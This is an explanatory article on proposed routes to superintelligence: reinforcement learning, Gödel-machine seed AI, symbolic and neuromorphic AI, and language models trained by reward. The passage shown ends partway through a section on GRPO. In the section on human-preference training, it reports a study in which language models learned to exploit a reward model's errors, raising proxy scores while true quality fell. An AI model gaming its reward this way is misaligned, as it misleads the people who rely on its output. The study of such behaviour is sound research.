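# Reinforcement learning, proof-based seed AI, symbolic AI and neuromorphic AI as routes to superintelligence

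## Superintelligence and the four proposed designs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. For decades, researchers have proposed ways to build one. Four of the proposals are reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards; proof-based seed AI, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is acceptable; symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules; and neuromorphic AI, which takes its methods from the brain. The leading AI systems in 2026 are large language models, which first learn to predict text and then train further on rewards.

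The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* used slightly looser wording, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI to augment human intellect. In that version, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Neither definition depends on how the system is built, and the 2014 one also leaves open whether it would have conscious experience.

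Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much lower bar than superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Time and technology are limited because, with enough of both, the experts could build a superintelligence themselves and hand it the problem. This standard is stricter than Bostrom's, which compares the machine with individual people. A system that matched experts in every field without surpassing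 them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

Superintelligence also requires breadth. DeepMind's AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go and its AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, but Genewein and colleagues exclude both because each works in one domain. Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence, but the word on its own means the general kind. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. It would not be a superintelligence while it was only average at the rest.

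Behind these informal levels is a mathematical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of the DeepMind paper, published in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance over every task that a computer could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all tasks μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the task, so simpler tasks get more weight. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. The measure counts success in rewards, but this is a weak reason to see reinforcement learning as the natural design. The score defines what a system should achieve, and training by reward may not be the best way to achieve it.

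The general advantages of machines do not favour any one of the four designs, because all four would have them on ordinary digital hardware. Faster hardware speeds a program up, its owners can copy it with its memory intact, and the copies can share what each has learned. Given these advantages, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability.

### Neural networks and formal proofs

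The four designs draw on two very different kinds of techniques. One is the neural network, a program made of many simple, connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes on an output. Training, not a programmer, sets these strengths, which are called weights or parameters. The usual method is gradient descent, in which the computer measures how wrong the network's output is, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats.

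For example, a network with a single weight w might be trained to turn the input 2 into the output 6. It outputs 2w, and its error is (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the error is 16 and its slope is −16, so the error falls as w rises. A step of one tenth of the slope's size raises w to 2.6 and cuts the error to 0.64. The next step raises w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3, the right answer.

A transformer is a type of neural network for sequences such as text, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers. Each layer adjusts these lists by drawing on the other words in the passage, and the network's weights determine how much each of those words counts. "Bank" therefore gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The network then uses the adjusted lists to compute a probability for every possible next word. In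 pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, gradient descent raises the probability of the word that actually came next, over a very large body of mostly human text. Such models now have hundreds of billions of weights, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer.

A formal proof is a list of statements in which each is either an axiom, which is accepted without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Suppose the axioms are "if the battery is flat, the robot stops" and "the battery is flat". The rule of modus ponens permits B whenever the list contains A and "if A then B", so the next line can be "the robot stops". A computer can check this step from the shape of the sentences alone, without any information about batteries. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as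 Empirical Inquiry*, call this view of logic the "symbol game". Mathematicians now write formal proofs with proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

Axioms can describe machines as well as numbers. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) gives axioms for how a processor's state changes from one step to the next, and for rewards. In one example, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11. If the axioms describe the hardware incorrectly, a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion about the machine. Gradient descent needs no such description, but it gives no guarantee of how the network will behave on inputs unlike those in its training.

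### The four designs

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward, without being told which action is right. A reward may come many steps after the action that led to it, so the system must also work out which earlier actions were responsible. It chooses each action by a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton laid the foundations in a series of papers that began in the 1980s, for which ACM (2025), the computing society, gave them its Turing Award. A standard example is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program. It used a single algorithm and no examples of human play to learn several board games, and it beat Stockfish, the chess engine that grandmasters train against.

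A seed AI is an initial AI, possibly quite a weak one, that can understand and rewrite its own code and so grow far beyond its starting ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed the term in a mailing-list message, defining it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it (Yudkowsky, 1999). A program that tried out changes to its code and kept whatever worked would meet this definition, which does not require proof. The proof requirement comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. *Seed AI*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, treats the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of a seed AI, though it is one of several possible specifications.

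Symbolic AI, also known as good old-fashioned AI or GOFAI, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reaches conclusions by rules and search. It took shape in the mid-1950s. Two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, stated its central claim in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a machine that builds and transforms structures of symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They said this was an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false. A typical symbolic AI program, built in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections. Its builders asked doctors how they recognised the infections and wrote the answers as hundreds of if-then rules, so the program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

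Neuromorphic AI borrows learning methods or organisation from the brain without copying all its biology. Bostrom (2014) uses the word in this sense in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, and suggests that researchers might extract enough of the brain's basic principles long before they understand it fully. An early example is the perceptron, a brain-inspired algorithm designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s, which adjusts the strength of its connections with experience. Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for chips whose neuron-like units exchange brief pulses, chiefly to save energy, but a brain-inspired program could in principle run without such chips.

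### Bostrom's list of routes

In his article, Bostrom describes five routes to superintelligence but does not predict which will reach it first. The four designs correspond only roughly to these routes.

| Route | How it would work | Nearest of the four designs |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | Programmers adapt the brain's basic principles for computers | Neuromorphic AI |
| Mathematics from first principles | Programmers work out a design with little or no help from biology | Proof-based seed AI; more loosely, symbolic AI |
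| Brute computation | Massive hardware makes up for missing insight | Reinforcement learning, in part |
| Whole brain emulation | Microscopes map a preserved brain slice by slice, and a supercomputer runs the copy | None |
| Enhanced humans | Genetic engineering and better institutions produce more capable people, who then build AI | None |

Proof-based seed AI fits well under the mathematics route. Bostrom discusses seed AI when describing that route, and wants its developers to be able to prove theorems about how the system will behave as it grows. Symbolic AI fits less well. It is also top-down, but the rules in the infection program came from interviews with doctors rather than from first principles.

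Reinforcement learning has no row of its own and appears in two places. Bostrom lists it among the things already known about the brain, which would put it with neuromorphic AI. He also classes AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser, as brute computation, and notes that the computing power it needs is physically impossible. The connection with the brain is real, though computer scientists did not copy the method from neurons. According to the publication Transformer, Sutton and Barto described temporal difference learning, in which a system corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one, years before anyone recognised the same algorithm in the brain's dopamine system.

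Neither emulation nor human enhancement is a new design for a mind. Emulation copies an existing mind, and Bostrom expected research on it to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced a working emulation. Enhanced people would still have to choose a design to build, though Bostrom argued that they would build it sooner and, with luck, more competently.

The article's list, published three years before the transformer, has no obvious place for large language models either. Brute computation comes closest, because much of their ability comes from their size, but Bostrom's example of it was genetic algorithms, which improve programs by mutation and selection.

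### What the four names describe

The names of the four designs classify systems by different features, so the designs need not be rivals. "Reinforcement learning" describes the signal from which a system learns. "Proof-based seed AI" describes a condition that a system must meet before it changes itself. "Symbolic AI" describes the form in which a system holds its knowledge, and "neuromorphic AI" describes where its designers got their ideas. For the most part, a system can have any of these features with or without the others. However, a program that proves theorems about itself must hold at least some of its knowledge as formal symbols.

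The Gödel machine is the clearest case of overlap. Schmidhuber's 2005 paper *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* presents Gödel machines as "universal RL systems", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Such a machine typically maximises its expected total reward over the rest of its life. While it searches for proofs, it can act by an ordinary reinforcement learning method such as Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Its axioms and proofs are strings of symbols, and if its builders used a brain-inspired network to choose its actions, it would belong to all four categories at once. The ingredients are still separable, because Schmidhuber allows any goal that can be stated formally, not only expected reward, and ordinary reinforcement learners do not use proofs.

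Less exotic systems also combine features of different designs. AlphaZero combines a neural network trained by reward with a search through explicit legal moves, and Newell and Simon held that symbol systems solve problems by searching. Their General Problem Solver, an early attempt to separate problem-solving methods from any particular subject, took many of its ideas from records of people thinking aloud. So a symbolic program can also imitate human cognition, at the level of reported thoughts instead of neurons.

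The camps disagree about which ingredient matters most. Newell and Simon called symbol systems "necessary" for general intelligence, meaning that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, has founded a company on the bet that superintelligence will come from systems that learn by experience without imitating human data. An engineer could still combine symbol processing and learning from experience in one machine.

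Today's leading language models fit none of the four categories exactly. Their developers pretrain a transformer on text and then train it by reward, at first mainly for responses that people liked and increasingly for answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and code. This second stage is reinforcement learning in the full sense, but most of what the models know still comes from pretraining, according to the publication Transformer. The models descend from the perceptron, but Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that the current paradigm is "not very neuroscience based". Their knowledge is stored in weights that no one wrote, although the proof checkers and test programs that can grade their answers are symbolic. Developers compare a new model with the old one by testing both, whereas a proof-based design would require a proof that the new weights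 are better.

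## Reinforcement learning from an agent's own experience

Some researchers see reinforcement learning as a route to superintelligence in its own right. They argue that a system that learns from human text will stay close to what humans know, and that learning from the results of its own actions removes this limit. Language models also train on rewards, but only after pretraining. David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn nearly everything from their own experience, and each now runs a company founded on that idea.

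### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and its environment, which interact in steps. The agent begins each step in a state s, such as the position on a chessboard. It chooses an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. A state should contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A chess position almost does, but a robot has to build its state partly from memory because a single camera image leaves out relevant information.

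The agent tries to get the largest possible return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps later counts as 0.35. With γ = 0.99, it counts as 0.90. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's average return if it starts there and follows its current policy.

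An agent could learn values by waiting for the end of each game and averaging the results. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. It corrects each estimate with the help of the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, and the step size α sets the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. Suppose the agent values its present state at 0.5, takes a step that earns no reward, and arrives in a state it values at 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the estimate of the first state's value based on this step is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the agent raises its estimate to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522, even though the step earned no reward. After ten such passes the estimate reaches about 0.64, if the second state keeps its value. The agent then uses this estimate to update the values of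 earlier states, and credit for a reward gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it.

The same error can improve the policy. A positive error means that the action turned out better than expected, so the agent makes that action more likely. It must also try actions that look worse, because otherwise it would never find out if it had misjudged them. In large problems a neural network computes the values, and each update changes weights that the network also uses for other states. This lets the agent estimate the value of states it has never seen, but an update for one state can also make its estimates for others less accurate.

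### AIXI, the theoretical ideal

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, first published in 2000, describes the best possible behaviour for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment and has unlimited computing power. At step k it chooses the action

a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] · w

where w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m.

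The formula is easiest to read from the end:

- Each program q is a guess about how the environment works, and U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. A guess counts only if it turns the agent's actions a into exactly the observations o and rewards r under consideration. Since the steps before k have already happened, guesses that contradict the agent's past drop out.
- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit guess gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. This is Occam's razor in numerical form.
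- The square brackets hold the total reward from the present step to the last step, m.
- Each Σ(o r) adds up everything the environment might return at one step, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. The arg max at the front picks the first action of the best plan.

No computer can evaluate w, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce the right output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever finish. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most time t. Choosing each action takes time proportional to t · 2^l. Even if l is only 1,000, a tiny program by modern standards, 2^l is about 10^301.

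AIXI also has a flaw that more computing power would not fix. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of U. For some choices, the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine will end all reward forever, so it never departs from the routine and never finds out whether this is true. AIXI gives a precise sense in which reward maximisation can amount to general intelligence, but a real agent also needs good starting assumptions, which the formula does not provide.

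### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best evidence for learning from experience comes from board games. Games suit research partly because they let researchers measure performance, as *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, a Communications of the ACM interview with Silver, notes in its introduction. Between 2016 and 2018, Silver's team at DeepMind published three programs, each built with less human knowledge than the one before.

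| Program | What it started from | Training | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules, human games, hand-written features of the board | 30 million positions from human games, then games against itself | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015; a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules only | 4.9 million games against itself in three days; 29 million in 40 days for a larger version | Beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0; the larger version beat AlphaGo Master, a later AlphaGo, 89–11 |
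| AlphaZero | Rules only, with no adjustments specific to Go | For chess, 44 million games against itself in nine hours | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish; also beat the leading shogi program and AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, which it did correctly 57% of the time, and then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. Its network takes in a position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search then plays out promising lines from that position and produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

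(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the real result, and the second pulls its moves towards those the search preferred. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and so on. The search acts as a teacher that is always a little better than its pupil, and no human has to provide it.

Most of the gain in strength between the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee and AlphaGo Zero came while the system still used human data. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero reports Elo ratings, which measure playing strength in Go and chess, of 3,739 for the version that beat Lee, 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master had the new network design and the new training method but still began from human games. These ratings do not support the claim in Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*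 that removing human data raised the rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Silver's company. A more careful comparison in the DeepMind paper does favour starting without human data. When the same network was trained only to imitate human games, it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

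Commentators took move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee for a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to the win. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, uses the move to explain why Silver and others think AI must discard human knowledge, since a human grader might have marked it down. But the program that played it was first trained on human games. The move shows that training by reward can take a system beyond its human data, but it doesn't show that the data holds the system back.

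DeepMind also returned to human data for the video game StarCraft II, which is harder than Go. StarCraft offers vastly more possible actions at each moment, and an agent that starts from random actions rarely finds a sensible strategy. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, began by imitating nearly a million recorded human games and received a penalty for straying too far from human play as it improved. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals and colleagues (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players.

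### The argument that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One of their examples is a squirrel rewarded only for being fed. To keep eating, it needs to recognise nuts, control its limbs, remember where it buried its stores, allow for winter and deal with rival squirrels. Nobody has to set perception, memory or social understanding as separate goals. By the same reasoning, they conjecture that a powerful enough reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence.

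Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number carries too little information to serve as the reward. People and animals balance conflicting aims, such as food and safety. An agent that tracks each aim separately can adjust when their relative importance changes, while an agent trained only on the total has to learn again.

Precup and Singh, who wrote *Reward is enough* with two colleagues, also helped to prove a limit on what reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) considers rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent should always go left or always go right, and either is acceptable as long as it never mixes them. If a reward makes both routines optimal, then left and right are each a best choice in every state, so any mixture is optimal too. No such reward can single out the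 two consistent routines. This case is easy to fix by adding a memory of the agent's first turn to the state, but the designer must know that the memory is needed.

Neither objection seems to refute a version of the hypothesis in which states and rewards can be as rich as the task requires. The time and resources needed for learning are the more serious problem. Evolution produced intelligence from something like a reward for survival, but it took billions of years and an entire planet. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge that they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so the hypothesis could be true and still be useless to an engineer.

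### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) makes a more practical argument. It argues that the best human data is running out, and that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside that data. It concludes that future agents should differ from chatbots in four ways. They would learn continuously over years instead of in short conversations, and act through instruments and software as well as words. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or a country's carbon dioxide emissions, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. They could also reason in ways that no human does.

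Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using the proof checker to test which ones worked. The example supports learning from results, but it also shows how useful it can be to start with human proofs.

Silver has since put the case more strongly in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, where he compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut. He also imagines releasing a language model in a society that believes the Earth is flat. He argues that the model would retain this error unless it could interact with the world, even if it kept improving its own code. That is plausible for a model that only reads, although the society's books might still contain contrary evidence, such as records of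 ships sinking below the horizon. The argument is weaker against a pretrained model that can also take measurements and train on the results.

Language models can contribute to new discoveries, although David Silver argues, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence*, that they can remix human knowledge but "cannot discover something genuinely new". DeepMind had already provided a counterexample in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. The discovery depended on feedback from outside human opinion, as Silver and Sutton would expect, but the models that proposed the changes had learned from human text. Steven Byrnes raised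 a separate objection in 2025, that Silver and Sutton's paper has no adequate plan for choosing rewards that would keep such agents safe.

### From games to the world

Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and very fast. If each of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games had been a one-hour laboratory trial, running them one after another would have taken about 560 years. Every game also ends with a clear result, and a program can always start another.

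Researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned its own model of what each move would lead to without being given the rules. This made its planning more general, but it still practised in a simulator that applied the rules correctly every time. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) moved a policy from simulation to a physical robot hand, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The team varied the simulated friction, weights and sizes so widely that the real hand was like one more variation. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, the hand completed the hardest scrambles 20% of the time.

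Simulation has a deeper limit when the goal is discovery. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, so an agent can find new truths about Go without leaving the computer. Mathematics and programming are similar. But programmers can only build a simulator of physics or biology from laws they already know or guess. An agent inside it could find surprising consequences of those laws, such as a better engine design, but not that one of the laws was wrong. Huang and Lin suggest that a reinforcement learner might derive "the laws of physics from first principles", but to do so it would need experiments in the real world at some point.

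### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, nevertheless plans to rely on simulation. Huang and Lin describe its planned "superlearner" as a system with no pretraining or imitation that would learn everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs through its own actions. This plan relies less on human data than the 2025 paper's leading example, which began from human proofs. Silver told WIRED that he would place agents in simulations where they learn to achieve goals and work together, but he said little about what the simulations would contain.

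Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation in its first major round, led by Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (Cooley, 2026). Cooley, the company's law firm, calls it Europe's largest seed financing to date. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, is also backing the company and offers the start-ups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). Six senior recruits joined with the title of cofounder, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn,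 2026).

The Next Web reported that the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap in April 2026, and its announcements since then have been about staff and computing power, not results. The investment is evidence of confidence in Silver's record, but it provides little evidence about whether the method works outside games.

One obstacle is sparse reward. A program playing against itself always has an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half the time and each result provides close to one bit of information, the most a win-or-loss result can provide. If an untrained agent completes a task once in a million attempts, the average attempt provides about 0.00002 bits, so the agent needs some 47,000 attempts to get as much information as it would from one even game. Random actions would cure a disease far less often than once in a million attempts. Pretraining helps because a model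 trained on medical papers starts with sensible attempts.

Designers can make rewards less sparse without human data by arranging tasks from easy to hard, or by rewarding an agent for reaching situations it has not seen before. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2021) describes a program that far exceeded average human scores on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an earlier DeepMind agent had scored zero because the first reward requires a long series of correct moves. The program kept a list of promising situations, returned to them and explored from there. Its most efficient version returned by reloading a saved game, which an agent cannot do in the real world.

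A general agent would also need a very large range of environments. The closest precedent to Ineffable's plan is XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which DeepMind could generate tasks automatically. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind reported that agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds could make progress on games they had not seen in training, including hide and seek. This is good evidence that variety produces broader skills. However, all the games came from one generator and had the same physics and kinds of objects, so the results do not show that an agent's skills would transfer to chemistry.

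Environments that resemble real work take more effort to build. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a start-up that raised $16 million to create simulated jobs for AI agents. Investors evidently expect demand for such environments. But people have to decide what a simulated office contains and what counts as good work in it, so human knowledge still enters through the design, even if the agent never reads human text.

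### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Sutton, one of Silver's mentors, disagrees with him about simulation. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. Nichols (2026) explains in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab starts from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for any AI to learn in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders apply the same argument to simulators, which are also far simpler than the world, and call synthetic data "a big mistake". An agent can hold only a rough approximation of its surroundings, so it must keep revising that approximation as its circumstances change.

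Bigger computers would not necessarily remove the problem, because the other computers and agents in the world grow more complex too. The idea has some older experimental support. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Anna Koop and Silver found that a small Go program did better when it kept adjusting its weights to the current position than when it used one fixed set for the whole game. Adjusting helped even though the rules of Go never changed, because the program was too small to represent every position well at once. It is less clear whether this holds for a network with a trillion weights, since a larger network has less need to specialise.

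Sutton's plan for such an agent is the Oak architecture. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, lists three special features. Every component learns continually. Each weight has its own step size, the α of the temporal-difference formula, which the agent tunes as it learns. The agent also keeps inventing abstractions. For example, it might notice that an open door is useful and make opening doors a subtask. It would then learn a skill for opening doors, learn to predict the skill's results, and plan with the whole skill as a single step. A long task becomes a short chain of skills, and the subtasks provide rewards along the way, which would help with sparse reward.

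Oak Lab eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans as it acts, using only 20 watts, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This is extremely ambitious. If the agent used every weight once per step and took ten steps a second, it would have only two trillionths of a joule for each use. It would probably have to leave most of its weights idle at any moment or run on very different hardware.

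Nichols (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* that Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners co-led an investment in the lab, which Javed announced in November 2026 without giving the amount. Sequoia has therefore backed both sides of the disagreement about simulators. Oak Lab is at an early stage and has not shown an agent that comes near its goal.

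The hardest technical problem for an agent that learns from its own experience is forgetting. When a neural network learns something new, gradient descent can overwrite the weights that held something old. The usual way to prevent this is to store past experience and train on it along with the new. For example, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program kept its last million frames and trained on random samples from them. Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, which saves memory and energy but leaves them without this protection against forgetting.

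Networks that learn for a long time can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about as low as that of a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small number of the least-used units during training, and networks trained this way kept learning.

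Sutton now describes forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind that algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital. The 2024 experiments do not establish this, because they measured how well the network learned each new task, not how much of the old ones it remembered. Resetting idle units makes room for new knowledge but does not stop new learning from overwriting weights still in use. Separate step sizes might help by slowing changes to well-established weights. A convincing test would have one agent learn many different skills in sequence, without stored data, and then perform the first ones again.

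## Language models trained further by reinforcement learning

The companies that build the leading AI systems train them first on human text and then by reward. Supporters of this method expect it to reach superintelligence with more computing power and a wider range of tasks. They argue that pretraining supplies broad knowledge that an agent starting from nothing would need an impractical amount of experience to gather. Training by reward can then improve the model beyond its human examples, wherever a computer can tell a good answer from a bad one. Both stages have kept improving with scale, and Transformer reports little hard evidence that this will stop soon.

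Some of the field's leading figures still doubt that scale is enough. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that progress now depends on research again. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It equals

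L = −log p(actual next token)

and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.5, it is 0.69.

A model needs more than grammar to predict text with very low loss. To predict what follows "127 × 43 =", it has to multiply unless it has memorised the answer. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a person can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. A model that reliably predicted the primes from the product would have to factor it, a skill the writer never used. Human ability therefore doesn't strictly limit what prediction can teach, though this doesn't show that real training gets anywhere near such skills.

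The loss falls very regularly as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81, which halves the part that scale can remove.

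The formula has two gaps that matter for superintelligence. It doesn't predict which skills appear at which loss, and it assumes a supply of new text that may be larger than what people have written.

### Training on human preferences

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described what became the standard remedy. People compared answers, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give the answers they preferred a higher score r. The difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

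P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model with this training to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for pretraining. So little training seems unlikely to have taught the model much about the world. The training mainly changed which of the model's existing abilities people saw.

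The raters' judgement limits this method, since they can't reward a proof for being better if they can't tell that it is. The reward model also only estimates their judgement, and a language model can learn to exploit the estimate's errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

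### Training with verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can replace the rater by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, running code against tests, or checking a proof in Lean. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these automatic checks as one reason why reinforcement learning became central, from 2024 onwards, to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

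The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate how well each answer was likely to turn out. As *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, GRPO does without this network by comparing several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, A, which *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards:

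A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

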